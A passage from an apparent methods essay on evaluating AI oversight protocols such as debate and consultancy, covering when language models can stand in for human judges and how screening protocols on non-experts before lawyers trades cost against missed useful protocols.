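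A language model could also supply the cheap verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to such mixed designs, advises against using a model if r² is below 0.2. Researchers must choose the questions for human judgment at random and collect human verdicts on them under every protocol. The last requirement matters because a model can predict people's verdicts well under one protocol and badly under another. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge overstated debate's advantage over consultancy by 12 points.

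Researchers can test whether a model could replace a human annotator. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaced one person at a time with a model and tested whether agreement within the group stayed equivalent. The model passed the test for film ratings but not for the accuracy of political statements. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used a non-inferiority test on 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% with the best prompt for each, and about 100 items were often enough to tell whether a model passed. However, both tests measure agreement with people on a fixed task. A model could pass and still react differently from a person when a debater challenges its first answer, so it would need a separate test under each protocol.

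### Starting with non-experts

Testing non-experts first is still sensible for most new protocols. At the $20 an hour that Bowman and colleagues' participants earned, 706 verdicts of 20 minutes each would cost about $4,700. Models may also change before researchers can recruit enough professionals. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that researchers cannot simply rerun an experiment with people whenever a new model appears, as they can with a benchmark.

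Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate protocols, of which three would help lawyers. Assume, purely for illustration, that a trial on non-experts passes 80% of the useful protocols and 30% of the useless ones:

| | Test all ten on lawyers | Test non-experts first |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on non-experts | 0 | 10 |
| Trials on 20 lawyers | 10 | 4.5 on average |
| Useful protocols that reach lawyers | 3 | 2.4 on average |
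| Cost | about $1,070,000 | about $530,000 |

Screening halves the cost and loses one useful protocol in five. False positives do little harm because the later trials on lawyers can identify them. Li and colleagues likewise argue that when a large, representative trial will follow, a pilot study can favour people in whom the effect is likely to be large, even if they are less typical of the target population. Rejecting a useful protocol is a more serious mistake than a false positive, since no later trial will correct it.

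The laboratory should therefore skip this screening for protocols that rely on professional skills, as perspective-based reading did in software engineering, and test them directly on professionals. For the rest, it could pick one or two rejected protocols at random in each round and test them on lawyers. Over several rounds, these trials would show how often screening with non-experts rejects a protocol that would have helped lawyers.
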